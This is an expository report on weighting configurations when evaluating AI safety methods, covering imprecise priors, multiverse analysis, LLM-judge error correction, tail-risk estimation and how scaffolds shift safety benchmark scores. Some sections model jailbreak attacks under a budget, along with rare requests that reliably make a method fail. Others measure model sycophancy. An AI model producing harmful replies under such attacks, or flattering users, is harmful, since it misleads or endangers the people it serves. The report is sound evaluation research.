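With the share of requests in the single-statement group fixed at 20 per cent, the voting system's estimated failure rate ran from about 3.6 to 6.2 per cent, a width of 2.64 percentage points. When they let that share vary from 5 to 35 per cent, the width grew to 3.82 points, which implies a range of about 2.9 to 6.7 per cent. Most of that width was already present when the share was fixed, so they concluded that more tests of the models would narrow the range more than better usage data would.

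That conclusion holds only for the range they chose, 5 to 35 per cent, which was an illustration. They also set the 20 per cent share without measuring it. They had no usage log, so they could not use the imprecise Dirichlet formulas they had set out.

The models' failure rates were also less certain than the width of the estimated range suggests. The estimate rested on 267 usable calls about nine substances, and all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of calls, the range was 4.8 to 40.7 per cent for the voting system and 0.4 to 33.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini, the best of the three models. They could no longer tell whether voting was better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

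### Worst-case rules

When the range includes both verdicts, we still need a rule for choosing a method. One rule is to pick the method whose lowest average over the set of priors is highest. Statisticians call this Γ-maximin, where Γ is that set, or Γ-minimax when they count losses instead of benefits. Economists know a similar rule from the work of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

With a fifth of the designer's prior in doubt, A's lowest average is 12.4 points and B's is 15.8, so the rule picks B. In a contamination class, the rule is a compromise between comparing ordinary averages (ε = 0) and comparing the methods only at their worst settings (ε = 1).

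The compromise suits safety work because it penalises a method that is usually good but occasionally harmful. The hypothetical third method, which removes 30 points at four settings and adds 42 at the fifth, has the same uniform average as B. When 20% of the weight is in doubt, the third method's lowest average reduction is 4.1 points, compared with 15.3 for B.

The worst-case rule gives poor advice if the evaluator admits every possible prior. B, which never removes fewer than 14 points, would then beat a method that removes 40 points at four settings and 13 at the fifth. With only a fifth of the weight in doubt, that method would beat B by 30.3 points to 15.3. The rule therefore needs a set of priors that excludes those nobody believes.

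Salako and Muhammad distinguish this kind of caution from robustness. Robustness concerns how far apart the bounds are, whereas a conservative assessor asks whether even the worst value is acceptable, which may have a clear answer even when the range is wide. Suppose an operator will adopt any method that removes at least 12 points. With a fifth of the designer's prior in doubt, A and B both qualify, although the evaluator can't say which is better.

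Reliability engineers use *conservative Bayesian inference* to assess critical software. The assessor wants to know the probability of failure on demand, and starts with some beliefs about it but no complete prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists typical beliefs, such as a given confidence that the failure probability is below some limit. The assessor considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures in testing, a uniform or Jeffreys prior can make the result dangerously optimistic.

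Salako and Muhammad show how much more testing this caution can require. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failing. If the assessor has a uniform prior over the failure probability, 4,602 successful tests in a row are enough. If the assessor instead states only how much weight that prior gives to three ranges (failure probabilities up to one in a million, from there up to one in 10,000, and above that), many priors fit those three numbers. Under the least favourable one, the program must pass 46,861 tests.

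Their formulas imply that this least favourable prior puts almost all its weight on a failure probability of about one in 4,200. At that rate, there is some chance of a failure in the next 46 demands. A much higher rate would make a failure more likely, but the long run of successes would have ruled that rate out.

An assessor who specifies too few beliefs can get a useless answer. Suppose the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges and the program then fails once. The worst-case probability that it will handle the next demands is zero, however many tests it has passed. This is because a prior that fits the assessor's beliefs can put all the lower range's weight on a perfect program, which the failure rules out, and the remaining weight arbitrarily close to certain failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the grounds that the assessor has given no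 reason to exclude it.

The priors in this work describe a failure probability, which is already an average over use. Zhao and colleagues assume that the operational profile stays constant, so their method doesn't address uncertainty about how often each configuration occurs. Tests also narrow the range of conclusions from their set of priors, but can't do so for a set of priors over configurations.

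An evaluator can still borrow the idea of stating only the weights that the evidence supports. Suppose the evaluator is confident that settings 2 to 4 will receive 80 per cent of the harmful requests and settings 1 and 5 the other 20, but knows nothing more. The designer's prior is one of many that fit this description. Across these priors, Method B's average ranges from 15.6 to 17.2 points and Method A's from 3.6 to 32.6. The evaluator can therefore predict B's performance from one rough fact about usage, but would have to find out how often operators choose setting 3 to predict A's.

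### Publishing every result

A more radical response is to publish every score and leave out the average. This is the idea behind multiverse analysis, which Bell and Kampman recommended. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in psychology in *Increasing transparency*. They reran the analysis behind a published claim, that fertility affects the religious and political views of single women and women in relationships differently, under every reasonable way of preparing the data.

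They varied five choices. One was which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, which earlier papers by the same researchers had defined in several ways. Another was whether a woman who said she was "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. After they removed combinations whose choices contradicted each other, 120 remained for the first study. The original paper had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity in that study (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations produced one.

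Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a popular way to display such results, the *specification curve* of Simonsohn and colleagues. A specification is one full combination of analytical choices. The researcher plots the estimates from smallest to largest and, below each one, marks the choices that produced it. Simonsohn and colleagues used the curve to re-examine a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the result depended on choices such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms.

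For methods A and B, the curve would show four settings at which B leads by 10 to 12 points and one at which A leads by 22. An operator who knows which setting to use can see which method is better there, and one who knows the mix of settings can work out the right average. Neither could do this from a published average based on someone else's weights.

The display can also show where a method fails. Linde and colleagues draw a tree that splits the results by the choices that change them most. For a reduced version of the hurricane data with 144 specifications, the tree showed that only one combination of four choices systematically gave negative estimates. A similar tree for a safety method might show that the method adds harm only at high strength and without a system prompt. That would be more useful to an operator than an average that includes those cases.

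A reader with no weights of their own is no better off, and most readers of a table with a thousand rows will want a summary. Many will count combinations, but a count such as "seven of 120" gives each combination equal weight, so it is a uniform average of yes-or-no results. Near-copies distort this average, as they did with the reworded prompts. If the evaluator splits setting 3 into five finer steps with the same scores, A goes from leading at one setting in five to leading at five in nine.

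Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from Hall and colleagues. Readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. But some specifications may be better justified than others, and several may be near-copies of each other. Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result from a justified specification as possible, even if it occurs only once. Rohrer and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that many readers will resist counting how often each result occurs.

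Researchers who use these methods also disagree about how to summarize the results. Steegen et al. said that a multiverse analysis does not yield a single value for the strength of the evidence, though they also suggested ways to calculate one, such as averaging the p-values. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint test across all specifications. In extreme bounds analysis, an older method from the economist Edward Leamer, the researcher reports only the smallest and largest estimates. Any weighted average falls between those two, so Leamer's bounds are the range of averages that all possible priors could produce. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, decline to read the frequencies of specifications as probabilities, but they still need weights for their central summary of the results.

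The sharpest dispute concerns a very large count. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined what previous research had linked to the generosity of welfare states. They combined 18 explanatory variables in every possible way, and crossed these combinations with different countries, periods, measures of generosity and statistical techniques. This came to 396,360,216 regressions. Each contains nine explanatory variables on average, which is how they arrived at about 3.6 billion estimates. (Linde and colleagues call these 3.6 billion specifications, which overstates the number of separate analyses about ninefold.)

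Most variables had a statistically significant effect in only 20 to 40 per cent of the estimates, and nearly all of them had both positive and negative significant estimates. Ganslmeier and Vlandas concluded that findings in the field are much less robust than researchers had assumed. Results for trust in institutions, one of three other topics they tested, were more stable.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the regressions should not have been on the list. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she showed that including unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings. Linde and colleagues report that the estimates became more stable after she removed most of those models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas had already restricted the list, once by dropping regressions with strongly correlated variables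 and once by keeping only the best-fitting 10%. The shares hardly changed either time, but Auspurg thinks selecting models by fit can also mislead.

In their *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas say that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the list assumes away the uncertainty the exercise is meant to measure. They add that over 65 per cent of the estimates for one variable, trade-union membership, are insignificant even on Auspurg's shorter list.

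That figure is also an equally weighted count, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds because an estimate may be insignificant either because the effect is absent or because the sample was too small to detect it. Auspurg's objection to the original headline seems right, since a share of 3.6 billion estimates means little if many come from analyses that no careful researcher would run, but the reply is right that someone must decide which analyses those are.

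A share of configurations can mean more than a share of specifications. Specifications are rival attempts to answer one question, and an answer isn't true just because it turns up often, whereas configurations are settings that people use. If 70 per cent of harmful requests arrive at setting 3, then A does better than B for 70 per cent of requests, and that figure is an actual frequency. The share misleads only when the evaluator counts settings without knowing how often people use them.

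### How wide the set should be

An evaluator who refuses to choose a single prior must still choose a set of priors, and the verdict may depend on that choice. With the designer's prior and ε = 0.05, B leads A under every prior in the set, though by as little as 0.04 points. With ε = 0.1, A may lead by up to 1.1 points. Limits on q also matter. With ε = 0.2, B leads by between 0.4 and 3.3 points if the evaluator rules out any q that puts more than 40 per cent of its weight on a single setting. If the limit is 50 per cent, A may again be slightly ahead.

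Lists of specifications have the same problem. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curve analyses on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski found only a small association. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Although both teams reported many results, each could still object that the other had chosen the wrong specifications.

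Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that choosing the important combinations gives researchers another way to influence the result, and they recommend registering the list in advance. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers to suggest the options. This makes it harder for one team to leave out an awkward result, but the researchers could all overlook the same options, and an unrestricted call for suggestions might produce the kind of list that Auspurg criticised.

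Making the set of priors as wide as possible is not a neutral choice, even if it looks modest. A developer whose method is behind benefits if the report calls the comparison inconclusive, and can produce that result by admitting enough far-fetched priors. The resulting doubt may keep the worse safety method in use. Linde and colleagues note in *IPMAN* that critics have accused some multiverse analyses of a similar "manufacturing of doubt."

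A set is most convincing when its limits come from evidence that readers can inspect, such as the length of a usage log or the range of settings that a product allows. Even a wide set sometimes gives a clear answer. Linde, Sun and colleagues reanalysed a study that linked a country's trade with China to how much its news media cover China. The estimated effect was positive in all 144 combinations of choices they tried. Any weighted average of those estimates is also positive, so readers who disagreed about all the choices could still agree on the direction of the effect.

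## Which kinds of configuration should be averaged at all

A company that runs a safety method knows which strength setting its product uses, but not what its users will ask or what an attacker will try. It may also doubt whether the model that scores the replies does so correctly. An evaluator could put a prior on the setting, the requests, the attacks and the scoring model, since all are parts of a configuration, and average over them. But the average describes results that someone will actually get only if the weights match how each part comes to vary.

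| What varies | Who decides it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users' inputs | Many people, with no interest in the evaluation | Average by frequency |
| The deployer's settings | The company or operator that runs the method | Use the setting that a stated tuning procedure picks |
| Attackers' inputs | Someone who wants the method to fail | Take the worst case within a stated budget |
| The judge and the answer format | The evaluator | Estimate the error and correct it |

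Users' inputs are the easy case, because they arrive with frequencies that the evaluator can use as weights.

Deployers choose their settings, and usually try to choose well. If a company ships a product at one setting, there is nothing to average over, so the evaluator should write down how the company picks that setting, follow the same procedure and score the result. A regulator who wants to know how the method will perform across a hundred companies should average over the setting, because it varies from one company to the next.

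An average over a list of attacks describes an attacker who picks one blindfold. Suppose a method stops nine known attacks completely and never stops the tenth. The average success rate is 10 per cent, but an attacker who has read the same list will use the tenth. The worst case over every possible input is no help either, since almost any method fails on some input. The evaluator therefore has to state a budget, such as the number of attempts and the access to the model that the attacker has. (Many people who misuse a model only copy an old attack. They do so with some frequency, so the evaluator can average over them as over other users.)

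The judge is a different kind of configuration because the product's users never interact with it. Changing the judge changes the reported score but not the replies.

### Averages and maximums for different readers

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *State of What Art?* by studying prompts. They tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, with many wordings of each task's instructions, and found that tiny edits could change accuracy substantially. On average, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46.

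They concluded that different readers need different scores. A developer who builds a product around one fixed instruction can search for the best wording, so the maximum is the relevant figure. A company presenting a new language model should report the plain mean over wordings, which shows how well the model copes with rephrasing. For a chatbot or a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

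combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − mean)]

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but its mean was only 0.17. Its combined score is 0.32.

The maximum suits settings that a deployer chooses, and the mean suits inputs that users choose. The combined score is harder to defend. It ranks a model with a maximum of 0.90 and a mean of 0.50 narrowly above one with a maximum of 0.54 and a mean of 0.53. But a chatbot's users, who write their own instructions, would do slightly better with the second model if the wordings tested are typical of theirs. They may not be, since Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write most of the wordings and weighted them equally.

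The maximum score is partly luck, because it is the best of around 200 wordings per task, each scored on 100 examples. The paper advises developers to check the winning wording on new examples.

### Judges and answer formats

Some of the variation between wordings may come from the scoring. For many of their tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 templates each and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a language model judge. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between templates' rankings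 of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

Averaging Gemma-2's rigid scores over the 12 templates would have mixed the model's ability with the scorer's failure to recognise its answers. The same problem could arise if a scorer searches for stock refusal phrases and a safety method teaches the model to refuse in other words.

Hua and colleagues did not rerun the earlier study's tasks, so they haven't shown that its results were an artefact. Their data also show that a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. When people marked a sample of answers by hand, 27 per cent of questions had at least one template that changed whether the answer was right. In a safety test, such a question could be a dangerous request that the model refuses under eleven wordings and grants under the twelfth.

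Judges make errors of their own, and averaging over judges puts those errors into the method's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for correct and incorrect answers, and it works equally well for harm. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, q₁ the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless replies that it clears. Then

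measured rate = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge makes the same errors with the method on and off, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured reduction = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true reduction

For example, method A at setting 3 actually lowers the rate of harmful replies by 40 points. Measured with a judge that flags 90 per cent of harmful replies and clears 95 per cent of harmless ones, the reduction is 34 points. With a worse judge that flags 60 per cent of harmful replies and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones, it is 20 points. The average of the two measurements is 27 points, which is not the reduction any operator will get. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because both measurements are too low.

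The better remedy is to have people label some of the replies, use those labels to estimate q₁ and q₀, and correct the score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Dividing 20 by the worse judge's factor, 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, gives 40.

This works only if the judge makes the same errors on everything it compares. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge scored Gemma 12.7 points behind and another scored it 11.5 points behind, so their average also has the wrong sign. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A correction that used labelled answers from each model put Gemma ahead, though by too much. A safety method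 that changes a model's style of reply could cause the same problem, so an evaluator should label replies with the method on and with it off.

There is still a good argument for using several judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when judges disagree about which systems are better, adding judges reduces the resulting error but adding test questions does not. But a larger panel averages out only the errors its members don't share, and Fiedler's two judges shared theirs. The size of Anand's effect also depended on which judges were on the panel. Unlike averaging over users, which describes real differences between them, averaging over judges is a way to estimate one true quantity more precisely.

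A judge can also be part of the product, for example when a company uses one to screen replies before users see them. The judge is then one of the deployer's settings, so the evaluator should test the version the company runs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a deployed judge uses one phrasing of the scoring instruction, and any effect of that phrasing carries into its scores. To detect this effect, testers have to reword the instruction and score the same replies again, because repeated runs with the same phrasing won't reveal it.

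### One evaluation with several rules

Suppose a company is choosing between methods A and B for a single product. It states in advance that it will tune each method by scoring all five strengths on a sample of harmful requests from its logs and keeping the strength that removes the most harm. This picks setting 3 for both methods. The company then measures both again on fresh requests.

Its logs show that 80 per cent of ordinary harmful requests are direct and 20 per cent are indirect. The reductions at setting 3, in percentage points, are:

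| | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.8 | 45 | 16 |
| Indirect requests | 0.2 | 20 | 26 |
| Average over ordinary users | | 40 | 18 |

For attackers, the company sets a budget of an ordinary account and 100 attempts. Its testers find three kinds of attack within that budget. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model carries out under each:

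| | No method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 80 | 30 | 45 |
| Attack 2 | 60 | 58 | 40 |
| Attack 3 | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Attacker's best choice | 80 | 58 | 50 |

Attackers do best with attack 1 against the bare model, attack 2 against method A and attack 3 against method B. If they use their best attack in each case, method A lowers their success by 22 points and method B lowers it by 30. An equal average over the three attacks would have put A ahead, with an average reduction of 29 points compared with 25 for B.

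The worst-case comparison should use how much the attacker's best result falls, not the smallest reduction in any row. Method A's smallest reduction is 2 points, under attack 2, but nobody would have used attack 2 on the bare model when attack 1 worked better. The testers may also have missed an attack, so the true figures could be worse for either method.

The company now has two results for each method. It could keep them separate and set a limit on one. For instance, rejecting any method that lets more than 55 per cent of the best attacks succeed would leave only B. Or it could weight the results by the share of harmful requests that come from skilled attackers. Method A is 22 points better for ordinary users and 8 points worse under attack, so it prevents more harmful replies unless attackers send more than 73 per cent of harmful requests. If a successful attack does ten times as much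 harm as an ordinary harmful reply, the threshold drops to about 22 per cent. The company may not know the exact share, but it may well know whether the share is above or below 22 per cent.

### When settings go with particular users

Different kinds of variation can depend on each other even when each has its own rule. Suppose a method has a strong and a weak setting, and each receives half of all harmful requests. Half the requests are technical and half are everyday. The method removes 40 points from technical requests at the strong setting and 5 at the weak one. It removes 10 points from everyday requests at either setting.

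If the two kinds of request are spread evenly, the average is 16.25 points. It is 25 if operators with technical users all choose the strong setting and 7.5 if they all choose the weak one. The overall shares are half and half in all three cases, so an evaluator who knows only those shares can't tell which average is right.

Attackers who can choose among operators also create a correlation, between where attacks are attempted and where they succeed. Suppose that ten operators of equal size run the same method, and that attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time at nine of them and 70 per cent at the tenth. The average over operators is 25 per cent, but attackers who can open an account anywhere will go to the tenth. The regulator who averaged over operators for ordinary users should not do so for attackers.

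### When a mean is enough for rare, severe harm

Even ordinary users can produce rare failures that a mean describes badly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When they took only the most predictable reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent.

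(These figures rely on a judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one flagged reply for 63 per cent of requests. The judge was probably better than that, because only 17.9 per cent of requests got a flagged reply from the safest of the five models.)

They then had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to get past the safety training. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from an estimated one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst rewording. This is compatible with the steady scores that Hua and colleagues found, because a thousandfold rise from one in a million to one in a thousand moves an average score by only a tenth of a point.

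The mean can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one wording of a request has a 19 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply and 24 other wordings each have a one-in-a-million chance. With equal weights, the mean is 0.76 per cent. If the wordings are weighted by how often people use them, and one person in 10,000 uses the first, the mean is 0.002 per cent, about 380 times lower. An evaluator who never tried the first wording would report a mean of one in a million.

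Angell and colleagues also estimated how risky the worst request in a deployment will be. They used the calculation for the best of n tries, with the riskiest request in place of the best score. If one request in 1,000 carries a risk above 10 per cent, a deployment with 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such request, and a deployment with 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Their predictions from 30 per cent of the rewordings were close to the worst risks in the other 70 per cent. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups. Requests from a new product's users would be harder to predict.

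*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) forecasts failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. Gemma-3N-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 on 90 risky prompts with three replies to each. With 100 replies to each, their failure rates implied 19,504 and 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries. Taking more replies doesn't fully explain the difference, because a small sample is noisy but not biased, and the rates from the larger sample correspond to scores of only about 0.88 and 0.92 on the original scale.

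The forecast of 19,504 also assumes that all 100,000 queries resemble the 90 prompts, weighted equally. If only one query in 1,000 resembles them and the rest cause no failures, Gemma would fail about 20 times and GPT-OSS about 8.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS when Broadwater counted only harmful replies, 11.37 times as often when he added replies that did not clearly refuse, and 2.49 times as often when he also added gibberish. Averaging these ratios would not help a deployer, who needs the ratio for their own definition of failure.

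Broadwater's formula assumes that failures are independent, and he excludes correlated and adversarial behaviour. Calculating the expected number of failures requires only the right average rate, not independence. But the chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent. If they are, and each of Q queries fails with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^Q.

A mean is enough when harms add up, as with insults, where 20 are about twice as bad as 10. It can also be enough for severe harms, provided that the score includes severity and the weights cover the rare inputs that cause them. It is not enough when a single failure would be intolerable. Suppose a method halves the rate of such a failure from one in a million to one in two million. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Over 10 million, it falls only from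 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. A company that can't accept even one failure should not accept any of these risks.

The mean also doesn't show whether someone can cause the failure on purpose. Two methods may both fail once in a million queries, but one fails at random and the other fails every time it receives a particular rare request. Both would harm ordinary users equally, but an attacker who finds that request can make the second method fail as often as the budget allows.

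## How much results vary across configurations, and when the prior changes the verdict

Two evaluators who weight configurations differently will still favor the same safety method if each method removes about the same amount of harm in every configuration, or if one method beats its rival in all of them. How often either condition holds depends on how much scores vary across configurations. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on this variation for language models, but much less for safety methods.

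### How far apart two averages can be

The *total variation distance* between two priors is the share of the weight that someone would have to move to turn one prior into the other:

TV(π₁, π₂) = ½ Σ |π₁(c) − π₂(c)|

It is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors that give weight to entirely different configurations. The limit already given for misplaced usage weights applies to any two priors, with this distance as the misplaced share:

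|A(π₁) − A(π₂)| ≤ TV(π₁, π₂) × (max f − min f)

This holds because moving a unit of weight from one configuration to another changes the average by the difference between their scores, which can't exceed the range. The change reaches this limit when all the moved weight goes from a lowest-scoring configuration to a highest-scoring one, or the reverse.

For the invented method A, the uniform prior and the deployment distribution differ by 0.15, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.15 at the five settings. The distance between them is half the sum of these differences, or 0.5. Scores range from 2 to 40, so the gap between the two averages can be at most 0.5 × 38 = 19 points. The actual gap is 18.25, close to the bound because switching from the uniform prior to the deployment distribution shifts weight to setting 3 from settings that score almost nothing. For method B, scores span only 4 points, so the bound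 is 2 points, and the actual gap is 1.6.

To check whether the verdict can change, the evaluator should apply the bound to the difference between the methods' scores. Method A's score minus method B's is −12, −12, 22, −10 and −11, a range of 34 points. Under the uniform prior B leads by 4.6 points, so any prior that puts A ahead must be more than 4.6/34, or about 0.14, away from the uniform prior. Under the designer's prior B leads by only 1.2 points, and moving 4 per cent of the weight to the configuration where A leads is enough to put A ahead overall.

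### Six models in three scaffolds

A *scaffold* is the software around a language model that decides what the model sees and how many times it runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much scaffolds change scores on safety benchmarks. Six models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model can reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises a draft, which the first copy may revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

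The questions tested social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), whether a model refuses the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench combined), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras registered the main study in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

| | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
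| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras had decided beforehand to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if its effect was within 2 points either way. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met this standard, and map-reduce clearly didn't.

A single figure for the effect of scaffolds requires weighting the three. Equal weights give an average of −3.0 points. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of use goes through ReAct and 5 per cent through each of the others, the average is −1.1. (Both averages are this report's arithmetic on Gringras's results.) Judged by his 2-point margin, scaffolds matter under equal weights but not under the hypothetical usage shares. The average crosses the margin when map-reduce's share reaches about 18 per cent, so an evaluator needs only a rough idea of how common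 map-reduce is.

The bound is looser here than it was for method A. The distance between these two priors is 0.57 and the effects span 6.5 points, so the averages could differ by up to 3.7 points, but they differ by only 1.8. Half of the weight that moves to ReAct comes from the multi-agent scaffold, which has the same effect as ReAct, so moving that half doesn't change the average.

Reweighting can also change which model looks safer. DeepSeek V3.2 gave safe answers 70.2 per cent of the time in direct use, compared with 67.0 per cent for Llama 4. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek fell to 55.1 per cent and Llama rose to 67.9. If all use is either direct or through map-reduce, DeepSeek has the higher average as long as map-reduce makes up less than 20 per cent of use. With equal weights on direct use and the three scaffolds, Llama averages 68.8 per cent and DeepSeek 66.8. The ranking changes even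 though scaffolds explain only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes in Gringras's study, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored higher than DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 in direct use and in every scaffold. No weights over the scaffolds could displace it among those five, although its lead over Llama shrank to 1.8 points under map-reduce. (The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher still, but Gringras had no usable sycophancy results for it, so its averages cover fewer questions.)

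The average over models can hide large effects too. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points overall, but Opus's share fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, and Llama's rose by 18.8, from 11.0 to 29.8. A company that has already chosen Opus needs the figure for Opus, because from the pooled result it would wrongly conclude that map-reduce wouldn't make its product more sycophantic.

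Even the −7.3 depends on how the four question sets are weighted. Gringras pooled the answers, so BBQ and TruthfulQA, with about 800 questions each, count for more than the other two sets, with 500 each. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and the BBQ score by about 8, and raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4. With equal weights, the loss is a little under 5 points.

Under map-reduce, models refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at refusals of harmless requests would report an improvement. The weights on harmless and harmful requests within a benchmark are therefore also part of the prior.

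Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite score over this mix of benchmarks. Reliability would be 1 if the models' composite scores differed only because of lasting differences between the models, and 0 if they differed only because of the test conditions. His estimate is 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether the composite score is reliable. He concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on a single score of this kind, which seems right.

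### What the label "map-reduce" covers

Much of the map-reduce effect may come from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. Its splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model worked on each part without seeing them. Gringras put the options back for five models on 200 questions. Four recovered 40 to 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama recovered nothing.

He also tried the map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular framework. This chain shows the model the original question at every step, and it lowered DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions by 4 points, compared with 28 for his own version. The test was small, but it suggests that an evaluator could carefully estimate how often developers use "map-reduce" and still get the average badly wrong by testing an unusual version of it.

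The instructions inside a scaffold also affect accuracy. In another experiment, Gringras compared chains that all made the same four calls to the model but told it more or less insistently to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by no more than 4 points in any model. The most insistent version lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral. Much of the loss came from models replying more often that they couldn't tell, even though the passage contained the answer.

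Question format alone can change a verdict. Gringras asked 70 of the sycophancy questions both with and without answer options. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1 to 42.1 per cent with the options but trailed it by 60.0 to 75.0 per cent without them. Weighting the two formats equally produces an exact tie. A deployment prior would favour Opus, because people who ask a chatbot for its opinion seldom supply a list of answers. However, a judge model scored the open answers and a simple program scored the multiple-choice ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

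Gringras built most of his test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains well outside the margin. Map-reduce also lowered measured safety under all 18 combinations of analytic choices in his main specification curve. So the result doesn't depend on those choices, but we can't tell from this whether other developers' scaffolds would have the same effect.

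### Judge instructions and random seeds

An evaluator can change a model's safety score substantially without changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each reply was harmful, using 12 different sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether they told the judge to check a reply claim by claim or assess it as a whole, and in whether they cast the judge as a safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

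This produced 28,812 judgments, of which 27,485 were usable. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful varied from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, a range of 24.2 points, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Rewording the instructions without changing the type of assessment or the judge's role changed DeepSeek's share by up to 20.1 points.

Different weights on the 12 instruction sets would therefore change the reported rates a great deal, but the order of the models much less. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 sets. GLM-5 and Sonnet were the least stable pair. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, their order differed between some of the instruction sets in 84 per cent of the samples.

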